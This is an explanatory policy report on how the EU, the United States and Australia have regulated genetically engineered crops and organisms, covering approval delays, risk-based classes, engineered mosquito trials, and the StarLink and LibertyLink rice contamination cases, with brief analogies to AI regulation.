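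The 2001 directive limited each first consent to ten years. It also required monitoring, so that officials would have evidence from actual use when the developer applied for renewal. If the developer applies at least nine months before the consent expires, it can keep selling until officials decide. A country with new evidence of a risk can suspend sale or use on its own territory in the meantime.

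Since 2004 developers have sought approval for most engineered crops under a separate law on food and animal feed, Regulation 1829/2003, which can also cover permission to grow them. The developer still applies through a national authority. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the Union's scientific agency for food, then assesses the risks. The Commission drafts a decision, and the member countries vote on it in a standing committee and, if necessary, again at a higher level.

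### One approval for each event

Each consent for a crop covers a single transformation event, which has its own identifier. Once the EU has approved an event in maize for growing, breeders can cross it into many ordinary maize varieties without a new safety decision. The inserted DNA stays the same while breeders adapt the plant to different soils and climates.

A cross between two approved events needs a further approval. The scientific reason is that the inserted genes might affect each other. For example, two insecticidal proteins might be more toxic together than separately. The number of possible crosses rises quickly with the number of events. Four events can combine in 11 ways: six pairs, four sets of three and one plant with all four. *Assessment of genetically modified cotton GHB614 × T304‐40 × GHB119 × COT102* concerns a cotton plant with all four of its events, for which EFSA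 received an application in June 2017. To limit the paperwork, later rules let one application cover a cross and the smaller combinations that appear among its offspring.

Assessing even a simple cross can take years. EFSA received the application for a cross of two herbicide-tolerant maize events in November 2016 and accepted it as complete in February 2017. It then had six months to give an opinion, not counting pauses for more data. It published the opinion, *Assessment of genetically modified maize GA21 × T25*, in early 2023. The application covered only imports and processing, so EFSA did not have to consider the effects of growing the maize in Europe.

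Politicians also voted often on crosses, which were the subject of 24 of the 66 higher-level votes on engineered food and feed that the European Commission lists between 2004 and early 2015. Renewals can take less work, because one application can cover several products. In 2016 Bayer filed a single application to renew the approval of two oilseed rape events and their cross, according to *Assessment of genetically modified oilseed rape MS8, RF3 and MS8×RF3*.

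### The halt in approvals

The Union approved no new engineered crops from October 1998 to May 2004, though it never passed a law to stop approvals. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the Union had rules for labelling GMOs and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to prevent the required majority, and the Commission largely stopped putting applications to a vote.

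The 2001 directive met some of the objectors' demands, but France and Italy still abstained when governments adopted it, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2001). Fuller rules on labelling and tracing took effect in April 2004. The next month the Commission approved imports of a sweet maize called Bt11 for food, although six countries had voted for it, six against, and three had abstained. The halt therefore ended because the Commission was willing to act without the support of a majority of governments.

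The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" in breach of trade rules, because the Union had failed to finish its own approval procedure. The panel also found that six countries had banned particular crops without an adequate risk assessment. It did not decide whether the crops were safe or dispute the Union's right to require approval before sale.

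### Three applications to grow a crop

Approvals resumed after 2004, but almost all were for imports. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) found that the EU had approved only three GMOs for cultivation since 1990.

MON810, a maize from the American company Monsanto, was the most successful. It makes its own insecticide against the corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel into the stalks. Monsanto applied in France in 1995. In 1998, before the halt, ten countries voted in favour, one against and four abstained, which was enough for approval. By 2013 farmers were growing it on 148,660 hectares, 92% of them in Spain. Nine countries had banned it with safeguard measures.

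Monsanto applied to renew the approval in 2007, and EFSA supported renewal for cultivation in 2009. More than ten years later, the Commission had still not decided. Spanish farmers could keep planting MON810 because an existing consent remains valid while a renewal is pending. The ten-year limit was meant to make officials review the evidence again, but here they could avoid a decision without taking the crop off the market.

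The Amflora potato had no earlier consent to rely on. The German company BASF designed it to produce a starch suited to making paper. Swedish officials received the application in August 1996, and EFSA had found no significant risk by early 2006. In 2007, ten countries voted for it, eleven voted against it and six abstained.

Scientists also disagreed about Amflora. It contained a gene that makes bacteria resistant to certain antibiotics. Its developers had used the gene to identify the plants that had taken up the new DNA. The 2001 directive required countries to phase out such genes where they might cause harm. EFSA reviewed the question again and supported approval in 2009, although two of its experts dissented. The Commission approved the potato in March 2010, more than 13 years after the application.

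BASF gave up on it less than two years later. In January 2012 the company announced that it would move its plant science division to the United States, a decision the Canadian magazine Policy Options attributes partly to the long wait. In December 2013 the Union's General Court cancelled the approval because the Commission had relied on EFSA's 2009 opinion without sending its revised decision back to the national committees.

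Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in Spain in 2001 to grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507, but never got permission. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005, but the Commission did not put the maize to a vote until 2009, when six countries supported it, twelve opposed it and seven abstained. Pioneer sued, and in September 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to take the next step.

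The Commission then sent the decision to ministers. In February 2014 only five countries supported 1507, while 19 opposed it and four abstained. Opponents still lacked the weighted majority needed to reject it. The rules at the time required the Commission to adopt its proposal if ministers reached no decision, but the Commission did not adopt it. Another round of votes in 2017 was also inconclusive.

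### Votes without a result

These votes are so often inconclusive because the Union requires a qualified majority both to approve a proposal and to reject it outright. Since November 2014, a qualified majority has meant at least 55% of the countries, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. Before that, each country had a fixed number of votes, and for several years a qualified majority required 255 out of 345.

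In its 2015 review, the European Commission reported that EU countries had never reached a qualified majority for or against a GMO since the 2003 regulation took effect. They came closest in 2011, when 17 countries with 251 votes supported importing food and feed from 1507 maize, four votes short of a qualified majority. Three years later, only five countries supported letting farmers grow the same maize.

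After an inconclusive vote, the decision goes back to the Commission. The general rules now allow it to approve the product but do not require it to. However, the Commission believes it cannot legally leave a valid application undecided forever. It has approved imports fairly regularly over many governments' objections, but has been much more reluctant to approve cultivation.

### What caused the delays

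*Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) has the best figures on approval times. The European process took an average of 1,763 days, or nearly five years, between 1996 and 2015. The table compares the length of the stages with the limits in the 2003 regulation, although some of the earlier applications began under older rules. The stages do not add up exactly to the total because some applications had missing dates.

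| Stage | Legal limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| National authority | Acknowledge within 14 days and pass on without delay | 263 days |
| Scientific assessment | 6 months, with pauses | 929 days |
| Political decision | 3 months for a draft, followed by votes | 594 days |

The study counts every day, including those the company spent collecting data, so the averages do not show how often officials missed their legal deadlines. They also cover only successful applications, which excludes the application to grow 1507, however long it was pending. Nearly all the approvals were for imports, and these applicants could use results from field trials outside Europe. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long a company would need to take a new crop from a European trial to European farms.

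Scientific assessment took more than half the time, so votes cannot fully explain how long approval took. Assessment also became slower over the period, while the political stage became shorter. For 26 events that both sides assessed, the comparable stage took 995 days in Europe and 686 days in the United States, where no group of governments votes on the outcome. Scientific review can evidently be long even without a European political dispute. But the times do not show whether the extra questions uncovered real risks or officials were being cautious about a controversial product.

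Politics explains the votes better. The same three economists examined votes from 2003 to 2015 and found that the crop and its new trait hardly mattered once they knew which country was voting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fit of their model of the higher-level votes was 0.44 with countries alone and only 0.47 when they added the crop, the trait, the intended use and the developer's home region. Austria always voted against and the Netherlands always voted in favour. If countries were mainly responding to the evidence about each crop, their votes should have varied more between crops.

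The Commission's review similarly concluded that the objections were mostly not scientific. The Commission had an interest in that view, since it took the blame for approving crops that governments opposed. The contrast between the two votes on 1507 is also weaker evidence of politics than it first appears. Growing a crop can affect local insects and neighbouring fields in ways that importing its grain does not, so a government could reasonably support imports and oppose cultivation.

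Scientific review accounts for much of the wait for imports, which were usually approved, but political disagreement best explains why 1507 was still undecided long after EFSA had finished its work. Both delayed Amflora, because the dispute about its resistance gene gave governments and the Commission a genuine reason to hesitate.

### National bans

In March 2015 the Union tried to get around the deadlock by letting countries opt out of cultivation. Under Directive 2015/412, a government can ask a developer to exclude its territory from an approval. If the developer refuses, the government can ban the crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, as long as these do not contradict the Union's assessment of environmental risk. Governments no longer had to present a political objection as a scientific one. By October 2015, 17 countries and parts of two others had used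 the rules to exclude GMOs.

The opt-out left the Union's approval procedure unchanged, as a European Commission memorandum points out. Supporters of the opt-out hoped governments would stop voting against crops they could now ban at home. The 2017 votes on 1507 and MON810 again produced no qualified majority, which suggests that governments had not stopped.

The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for food and feed. This was harder to defend because farmers across Europe depended on imported soya, most of it genetically modified. In a debate recorded by the European Parliament (2015), a speaker for the proposal acknowledged that even in countries that voted against GMOs, farmers fed genetically modified soya to their animals. Parliament rejected the proposal by a large majority that October.

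### Gene editing

The 1990 and 2001 laws regulated organisms according to how people made them, whatever their traits. The European Union exempted older techniques with a long safety record, so plant breeders could sell plants made by using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, as they had done for decades, without GMO approval. Gene editing, which became much easier after scientists described the CRISPR tool in 2012, can make a chosen change at a chosen place in the DNA without leaving foreign DNA behind.

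In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants from newer mutation techniques came under the GMO rules, because those techniques lacked the long safety record of the older ones. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed a full application, while a plant with many random changes from radiation did not. The court could only interpret the existing law, and its ruling put pressure on politicians to redesign it.

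They eventually agreed on Regulation 2026/1388, which Parliament adopted on 17 June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to the Union's GMO rules in three decades. The regulation covers plants with targeted mutations and plants that have received genes from species they could breed with. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the regulation's two categories.

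Category 1 plants have changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding. According to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the GMO rules no longer apply to a plant once officials have checked that it meets the criteria. Each plant still needs a decision, but officials decide only its category and do not fully assess its safety. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides cannot qualify for category 1. All plants under the regulation that are not in category 1 are in category 2 and still need GMO approval, with some adjustments.

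Countries can still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, and organic farmers cannot use either category, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of GMOs, objects that the old controls will no longer apply to most of the new plants. Regnault-Roger and colleagues regret that the reform did not also give edited farm animals and micro-organisms a simpler route to approval.

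According to the European Commission, the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. The Commission first has to write the detailed rules for checking category 1 plants. Until the regulation applies, a company that wants to sell an edited plant in Europe has to apply under the same GMO laws as Pioneer and BASF.

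## How the United States and Australia sorted releases by risk

European law required official consent for every outdoor release of an engineered organism. The United States and Australia also began by judging releases one at a time, but they sorted them into classes and gave the less risky ones a quicker procedure. An agency with few staff can then concentrate on the unusual cases. It is hard to tell which cases are ordinary, though, especially since officials learn less about a class they review lightly.

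### The ice-minus bacteria

*Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium common on leaves, makes a protein on which ice crystals form easily. Without this protein, water on a plant can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing, so the bacteria make frost damage worse. In the early 1980s Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for the protein. They wanted to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on potato plants to compete with the ordinary kind.

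The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had prohibited such releases in its 1976 safety guidelines, issued the year after the Asilomar conference. It later began to allow exceptions, and in 1983 it approved the Berkeley test on the advice of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, so a private company could ignore them.

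The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin, sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge stopped the test. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), the judge ruled that NIH had changed its rules and begun approving releases ad hoc without the necessary environmental review. In February 1985, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the appeal judges agreed that NIH had not properly assessed whether the Berkeley test needed a full environmental impact statement. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that they kept that test on hold but lifted a wider ban on approving others. NIH lost because it had approved a new kind of experiment without adequately examining the consequences, not because the courts found the bacteria dangerous.

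The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) meanwhile took charge of such tests, treating the bacteria as a pesticide. In November 1985 it gave a Californian company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, permission to test a similar product called Frostban. It suspended the permission a few months later, after learning that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland offices. The company sprayed a strawberry plot on 24 April 1987, and Lindow's team treated its potatoes five days later. Activists pulled up plants at both sites. The treated plants suffered less frost damage, and monitors found little sign of the bacteria beyond the plots, but the bacteria never went on sale.

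### Permits, notifications and petitions

In 1986 the White House divided the regulation of biotechnology among three agencies, which were to use existing laws. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) acted through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which had authority over plant pests, meaning organisms that injure plants. In 1987 APHIS issued rules (7 CFR part 340) that required permission to import, move between states or release outdoors any engineered organism that might be a plant pest.

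APHIS counted an engineered plant as a possible pest if its developer had used genetic material from a plant pest. This covered most engineered crops, because developers usually inserted genes using *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. But a developer who used a different method and no pest DNA could avoid the rules, even if the finished plant would affect neighbouring farmers in the same way. Like a computing threshold for AI models, the test was easy to apply but only loosely related to risk.

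APHIS added two lighter options in 1993. Developers of familiar plants could send a notification instead of applying for a permit, and anyone who wanted to sell a crop could petition APHIS to stop regulating it.

| Procedure | Plants it covers | Time allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit for release | Those that do not qualify for notification, such as plants that make drugs | 120 days | APHIS sets them for each release |
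| Notification of release | Those that meet six criteria | 30 days | General standards for keeping the plant and its offspring from persisting |
| Petition | Those whose developers want to end regulation | 180 days | None after approval |

The six criteria exclude, among others, noxious weeds, plants containing genes of unknown function and plants with genetic material from human or animal pathogens. Notification is still a form of approval because APHIS checks that the plant qualifies, but APHIS does not write special conditions for each trial.

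Notification, the lighter option, soon became the normal one. Of the 959 field trial applications APHIS approved in 2004, 930 were notifications, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over Issuance of Genetically Engineered Organism Release Permits* (2005). By then APHIS had approved more than 10,600 applications covering about 49,300 field sites. USDA economists reported in 2006 that about 92% of applications had succeeded, so APHIS had refused at most about 8%.

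A developer can petition to free a crop from the rules altogether by showing that it is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than an ordinary plant of the same kind. If the developer shows this, APHIS must stop regulating the crop under that law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). European consents have to be renewed, but an American developer never has to submit evidence from commercial use after the crop is deregulated.

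The other two agencies fill some of this gap. The EPA regulates plants that make their own insecticide. A developer generally needs an experimental use permit from the EPA to test a pesticide on more than 10 acres, and must register the pesticide before selling it. Registration can carry lasting conditions, such as a requirement to plant some ordinary maize nearby so that insects do not become resistant. The FDA invites but does not require developers to consult it about food from engineered plants, a policy it confirmed in 2024. Developers have strong reasons to take part, since the FDA can act against unsafe food already on sale and food companies are reluctant to buy a crop the agency has not looked at.

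### What inspectors did not know

Auditors from USDA's Office of Inspector General visited 91 field trials in 22 states for their 2005 report and found that APHIS did not always know where the trials were. An application might name only a state and county, and APHIS did not always check afterwards whether and where the developer had planted the crop.

APHIS also approved notifications without seeing the developer's plan for keeping the crop inside the field. If inspectors later chose to visit the site, the developer could describe the plan verbally. The auditors called this self-certification and objected strongly because notifications made up nearly all approvals, so APHIS had no written plan for most of the trials it was supposed to monitor.

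Closer review before a release did not ensure closer supervision afterward. Plants designed to make drugs or industrial chemicals always needed a permit by then, and APHIS had publicly promised to inspect each such site five times during the 2003 growing season, but it did not inspect every site in the sample that often. Two large harvests of drug-producing crops sat in storage at the trial sites for more than a year without APHIS's knowledge.

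APHIS's own statistics made its supervision look better than it was. The agency reported on its website that 1.6% of 7,402 authorisations had involved a violation, but many of those authorisations had never led to planting, and inspectors had visited only some of the rest. The auditors found 13 violations at 11 of the 91 sites they visited, or about 12% of sites. The two rates measure different things, but only the auditors' rate is based entirely on inspected sites.

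These failures did not cause an environmental disaster. The auditors thought developers had mostly complied with the rules, and APHIS officials told them that even critics knew of no demonstrable environmental harm from the trials. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agency that does not know where a crop is growing would probably not notice if it spread slowly. Some engineered crops were found where they should not have been.

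APHIS accepted most of the 28 recommendations but refused to collect containment plans for notifications, saying its general standards worked. Ten years later, the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Controls over APHIS' Introduction of Genetically Engineered Organisms* concluded that the agency still needed to tighten its oversight.

APHIS now has better records. In the 2025 fiscal year it could map 848 planted locations and completed 505 inspections, 91% of which found no violation, according to its February 2026 slides, *BRS Stakeholder Meeting*. It sent 128 notices of violations, but only 45 resulted from inspections. The others came from sources such as developers' own reports and checks of their paperwork. An AI regulator should also expect to learn of most violations outside inspections, since a developer will usually see a problem in its own systems before an inspector does.

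### The rule of 2020

By the early 2000s APHIS thought its rules no longer fitted the technology. It proposed replacements in 2008 and 2017 and withdrew both. The first drew more than 88,000 comments, and some commenters on the second said it would hinder innovation. Its third attempt became law in May 2020.

The new rule exempted plants that breeders could have produced by conventional methods, including many gene-edited ones. It also exempted new plants with the same combination of crop, trait and biological mechanism as a plant APHIS had already reviewed. For example, if APHIS had cleared a maize plant in which a certain enzyme breaks down a weedkiller, another developer could insert a gene with the same function into maize without a new review, even if the gene was in a different place in the DNA. APHIS had previously required a petition for each transformation event, so the rule changed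 the unit of approval from the event to the type of plant.

Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant was exempt, and they could ask APHIS for written confirmation. At least 99 plants had been exempted by the end of 2024, according to ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024). Certain reviews under the rule took about 41 days on average, according to the Congressional Research Service. Consumer groups complained that most new plants would escape oversight. A grain trade association worried that foreign buyers might refuse shipments if nobody could tell them what American farmers were growing.

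Farm and environmental groups sued, and Judge James Donato struck the rule down on 2 December 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) is based largely on the rule's treatment of noxious weeds. A 2000 law had given USDA wider power over plants that harm farming, public health or the environment. In its 2017 proposal, APHIS had written that judging engineered plants only as possible pests was "not sufficient" to identify all their risks. But in the 2020 rule, it left out weed risk as a reason for regulating a plant and said the existing weed rules had worked well.

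Donato accepted that the law left this choice to APHIS, but he objected that the agency had not explained why its earlier concerns no longer mattered. Government lawyers offered a reason in court, but he ruled that it came too late. He also found fault with the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could have produced. Both sides had relied on a 2002 study by the National Academy of Sciences. APHIS quoted the study's conclusion that genetic engineering creates no new categories of risk, while the groups argued that the study rejected the agency's reasoning.

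The judgment applied only to the future, so plants APHIS had already confirmed as exempt stayed exempt. Similar plants developed later came under the old rules, which APHIS reinstated by March 2025.

### A chestnut with the wrong name

One petition, for a genetically engineered American chestnut tree, remained open throughout these changes. A fungus from Asia had killed most American chestnuts in the early twentieth century. Scientists at a state college in New York gave the tree a gene that helps it tolerate the fungus and planted the first engineered trees in field trials in 2006. APHIS received the college's petition for a line called Darling 58 on 21 January 2020 (APHIS 2022).

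The college later discovered that it had mixed up two lines, and that the trees it had been studying came from another transformation event, Darling 54, in which the new gene was in a different place. Woodworking Network's *University seeks comments on genetically-grown chestnut trees for federal review* describes how some supporters withdrew and the college sent a corrected petition in 2024. APHIS stopped regulating the tree on 28 August 2026, more than six and a half years after the first petition. According to ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (2026), APHIS concluded that the tree was unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than an ordinary chestnut.

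APHIS had published a draft assessment in 2022, before anyone corrected the organism's name, so a review can reach that stage without confirming the organism's identity. For an AI model, an authority could easily avoid this mistake by comparing the file that testers used with the file the developer plans to release.

### Evidence, workload and pressure

Some of the moves to lighter review had good evidence behind them. When APHIS introduced notification in 1993, it had several years of trials to draw on, and it limited the procedure to six crops it knew well, including maize, soybeans and cotton. In 1997 it extended notification to most other plants. This was harder to justify from experience, because the 1994 audit had found that APHIS lacked procedures for tracking inspection reports and following up possible violations. The 2005 auditors found that many developers sent in their trial results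 late or never. If the worst trials were the least likely to be reported, the trials would have looked better to the agency than they were.

APHIS has also moved plants back to closer review. Plants that make industrial compounds could at first qualify for notification. In August 2003, after the first contamination scandals, the agency required permits for all of them through an interim rule, which took effect before the usual consultation was complete. APHIS's *Introductions of Plants Genetically Engineered To Produce Industrial Compounds* (2005) explains that the agency wanted stronger rules for this small group until it had fully considered the issues. An AI regulator that gives a class of models lighter review would need a similarly quick way to reverse the decision.

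The 2020 rule's exemption for types of plant that APHIS had already reviewed was a reasonable use of experience, but the agency's explanation did not justify leaving out weeds. Industry pressure also played a part. Three weeks before the judgment, APHIS announced more kinds of exempt changes, and Bio.News' *APHIS gives many more biotech plants exemption from regulation* reports that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the main trade association, had worked with the agency on them. Those exemptions may still be sound, but the companies that benefit from an exemption should not be the only outsiders who check the case for it.

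The changes since 2025 have more to do with law and workload. APHIS cut its timetable for petitions from 15 months to six by publishing two notices instead of three and dropping its separate analysis of environmental effects. It defended dropping the analysis by citing a 2023 amendment to federal environmental law. Neither step followed from new evidence about crops. The agency's biotechnology staff also fell by 23%, from 81 to 62. APHIS has kept up with its permits so far. It issued 879 in the 2025 fiscal year, and release permits took an average of 45 days, against a limit of 120.

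Notifications have not regained their earlier share of authorisations. APHIS handled 14 notifications and 120 permits for releases that year, although the notification procedure was closed until February. These 134 authorisations covered 4,319 sites, about 32 each. The number of approvals can therefore be a poor guide to the number of releases, and the same would be true under an AI law that let one approval cover a whole family of models.

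More changes are likely. In its May 2026 *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), USDA asked the public whether it should regulate engineered organisms under its general plant pest rules instead of separate ones. It argued that decades of reviews had not revealed a materially different set of risks. In June APHIS sent a narrower rule to the White House budget office, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). The rule would exempt products that APHIS has already deregulated, as well as plants and microbes that the EPA regulates. APHIS had apparently not published it by early December, and petitions continued under the old system. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes one that APHIS announced on 9 November.

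### Australia's classes

Australia wrote a new law instead of adapting old ones. The Gene Technology Act 2000 took effect in June 2001 and created an independent official, the Gene Technology Regulator. The Act prohibits all work with engineered organisms except the classes of work it allows. Developers cannot avoid the law by choosing a different laboratory method, which they could do in the United States.

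| Class | Who reviews it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt work, such as experiments with harmless laboratory strains | Nobody in advance | None |
| Notifiable low-risk work in a suitable laboratory | The institution's own biosafety committee | None |
| Licensed contained work | The Regulator | 90 working days |
| Licensed release, limited and controlled | The Regulator | 150 working days, or 170 if the risk may be significant |
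| Other licensed release, including commercial sale | The Regulator | 255 working days |

The time limits exclude days spent waiting for information from the applicant. Even so, 255 working days is about a year, much less than the European average.

Most of the work never reaches the Regulator for a decision. Biosafety committees clear several hundred low-risk projects a year, and the institutions report them afterwards. Releases are much rarer. In February 2024 the Regulator licensed the commercial growing of a banana that resists Panama disease, a fungal infection that kills banana plants. The application was the 199th for a release since 2001, an average of about nine a year. The developers at Queensland University of Technology had field-tested engineered bananas for more than a decade.

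The Regulator considers only risks to people and the environment. State governments can restrict engineered crops to protect their markets, and several did so after the Regulator approved two types of engineered canola in 2003. Farmers in New South Wales and Victoria could not plant it commercially until 2008. But politicians could give their real reason for the restrictions without disputing the safety assessment. European governments have been able to do the same since 2015.

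Australia reviews its classes periodically and has both loosened and tightened its rules. In 2019 it stopped regulating organisms whose DNA had been cut by gene-editing tools and then repaired by the cell without a template, because the results resemble natural mutations. The same changes required a licence for laboratory work with gene drives, genetic elements that can spread through a wild population even if they do not help the organism survive. Regulators based both decisions on what an organism might do, and made the second before anyone had released a gene drive.

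One weakness of the law is that every field trial still needs a licence, even a trial of a familiar crop with a familiar gene. A national review in 2018 recommended matching scrutiny more closely to risk, and later draft legislation would add a permit for cases that need some checking but not a full licence.

### Engineered mosquitoes

Mosquitoes are a harder case than crops because they fly and can't be fenced in. The British company Oxitec engineers male *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue. Males do not bite, and in Oxitec's first strain, nearly all the offspring of released males died before adulthood. The company released this strain in the Cayman Islands, Malaysia and Brazil from 2009 onwards.

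In the United States, the FDA at first regulated the mosquitoes as an animal drug. In August 2016 it found that a proposed trial in the Florida Keys would have no significant environmental impact. Voters across the county supported a trial that November, but those in Key Haven, the neighbourhood where it was planned, voted against it. In 2017 the FDA handed responsibility for mosquitoes meant to reduce wild populations to the EPA, which regulates them as pesticides, so the company had to deal with a new agency for the same insects.

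Oxitec then applied for an experimental use permit for a second strain, in which only the female offspring die. The surviving males pass on the gene, which disappears over several generations. The EPA granted a two-year permit in May 2020 for up to 6,600 acres in Florida and Texas. The antibiotic tetracycline lets the females survive, so the EPA prohibited releases within 500 metres of places likely to contain it, such as sewage works and livestock farms. The EPA also required Oxitec to watch for surviving females.

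Releases began in the Keys in spring 2021, with about 144,000 males planned over 12 weeks. In 2022 the EPA extended the permit and added California, raising the maximum to roughly 2.4 billion insects. The company still needed state approval and never released any in California or Texas. State and local decisions did much to keep the trial far smaller than the federal permit allowed.

Target Malaria, a research group funded mainly by the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, planned smaller steps in Burkina Faso. Its long-term aim is a gene drive that would reduce the number of malaria mosquitoes. It started with sterile males, which could not spread a gene, and brought them into a secure laboratory in the city of Bobo-Dioulasso in 2016. The national biosafety agency approved a release in 2018, and in July 2019 the team let about 6,400 of them go in the village of Bana. The engineered males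 survived less well and moved around less than ordinary ones, which was useful to know before trying a strain meant to breed.

The second strain was fertile but produced mostly male offspring. It also had no gene drive, so the researchers expected it to die out. They released about 16,000 of these mosquitoes in another village on 11 August 2025, with the agency's approval. Eleven days later, after a campaign against the project by civil society groups and on social media, the military government suspended all of Target Malaria's work in the country and ordered the team to destroy its samples.

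The government had not published evidence that the insects had caused harm, and the suspension overrode its own regulator's decision. But the order could still take effect because the team had left the gene drive until last. If the insects had carried a working gene drive, officials could have closed the laboratory but might not have been able to remove the gene from the wild population.

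## When engineered organisms spread without approval

Some engineered organisms approved only for trials or a limited use have spread by accident. These accidents were expensive, but hardly anyone wanted to keep the organisms, and companies and grain buyers had reasons to help clean up. Other organisms spread because farmers copied unapproved crops that were useful to them. This happened in India and Brazil, where governments eventually legalised the crops.

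### StarLink maize

StarLink maize made a protein called Cry9C that killed insect pests. The protein withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestive fluids, as some food allergens do, so the EPA could not rule out that it would cause allergies. In 1998 the agency registered StarLink for animal feed and industrial uses only (EPA, *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn*, 2008). Growers had to agree to keep it out of food and exports. The agreement also covered ordinary maize within 660 feet of a StarLink field (Segarra and Rawson, *StarLink Corn Controversy*, 2001).

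The restriction depended on farmers and grain elevators, which buy and store grain from many farms, keeping apart two kinds of maize that look the same. But American elevators routinely mix deliveries. *The StarLink Case*, by Taylor and Tick, describes an early warning from December 1999, when a survey for the developer, Aventis, found that two of 230 growers had sold StarLink for food or export. Another 12.6% did not know what had happened to their crop after they sold it.

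The public found out nine months later, after a coalition of campaign groups opposed to the technology paid a laboratory to test taco shells from a shop near Washington. On 18 September 2000 the Washington Post reported that the shells contained StarLink DNA. The FDA had no test of its own to check the finding. Kraft confirmed the result and recalled the shells within four days. Recalls eventually covered more than 300 products.

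Aventis stopped selling the seed, gave up its registration and paid for the government to buy the 2000 harvest at 25 cents a bushel above the market price. By late October it had located all but 1.2 million of roughly 80 million bushels, including the maize from the buffer strips. But it estimated that 9.6 million bushels might already be in food products, and it could not trace the 1999 harvest at all. By the following April at least 78 seed companies had found Cry9C in their own seed, although StarLink had always covered less than half a percent of the country's maize area.

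Removing StarLink corn took about seven years. Grain elevators used a strip test that cost $5 to $7 and could detect one StarLink kernel in 400. The industry ran more than four million tests. The EPA's estimate of the highest likely exposure fell from 57 micrograms of Cry9C per person per day in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006. The 2000 estimate was deliberately cautious, and the agency's scientific advisers thought it considerably too high, so actual exposure probably fell by less. But in 2006, 99.99% of more than 412 million bushels tested negative, according to the EPA, and in 2008 the agency recommended ending the testing.

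Nobody has shown that StarLink made anyone ill. The CDC, the federal public health agency, identified 28 people who had apparent allergic reactions after eating maize products. None of their blood samples showed signs of an allergy to Cry9C. Some of the EPA's advisers doubted that the blood test was reliable, and in July 2001 they still could not name a safe level of the protein.

The commercial damage is clearer, though its size is uncertain. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, cites one estimate that maize producers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue. Another study found that StarLink cut the price of maize by 6.8% for a year. On annual sales of about $15.2 billion, that would be a loss of roughly $1 billion. Large harvests in Argentina and Brazil also hurt American exports at the time, so neither study could isolate StarLink's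 effect perfectly. The owner of Taco Bell agreed to pay its franchisees $60 million for lost sales, even though the recalled shells came from supermarkets, not its restaurants.

### LibertyLink rice 601

LibertyLink rice 601 had no approval for sale. Aventis began field trials in 1998 because the rice tolerated the company's Liberty weedkiller, but never applied to sell it, according to farmdoc, a University of Illinois farm information service. Bayer bought the company as the trials were ending. The trial rules required the developer to keep the rice from persisting in the environment or mixing with other plants.

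In January 2006, years after the trials, a customer of the rice company Riceland Foods found engineered DNA in rice from the American South. According to a timeline from KREI, a South Korean agricultural research institute, Riceland took its own samples in May and told Bayer in June. Bayer told USDA on 31 July, so the government learned of the escape at least six months after the customer's finding. By then the gene was in Cheniere, a conventional variety that farmers were growing commercially.

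USDA spent more than 8,500 staff hours on the case and visited over 45 sites, according to *USDA concludes genetically engineered rice investigation*. Both kinds of rice had grown at a Louisiana research station between 1999 and 2001, but investigators could not determine whether pollen or mixed seed had transferred the gene, or confirm that the transfer had happened there. They took no action against Bayer. They also could not explain how a second engineered rice, 604, had entered another variety.

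In November 2006 USDA made rice 601 legal because it closely resembled two varieties the agency had already cleared. The FDA had no health concerns. But Japan banned American long-grain rice, and the European Union's testing rules effectively ended sales there, which had made up as much as 10% of American long-grain exports.

The industry had to get the gene out of its seed to win those buyers back. The USA Rice Federation recommended that farmers plant no Cheniere in 2007 and that seed companies test all certified seed. Bayer and USDA supported the plan. Canada, which had been checking shipments at the border, found no rice 601 in its samples of American long-grain rice and ended its alert, according to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Update importer restrictions regarding LLRICE601* (2007).

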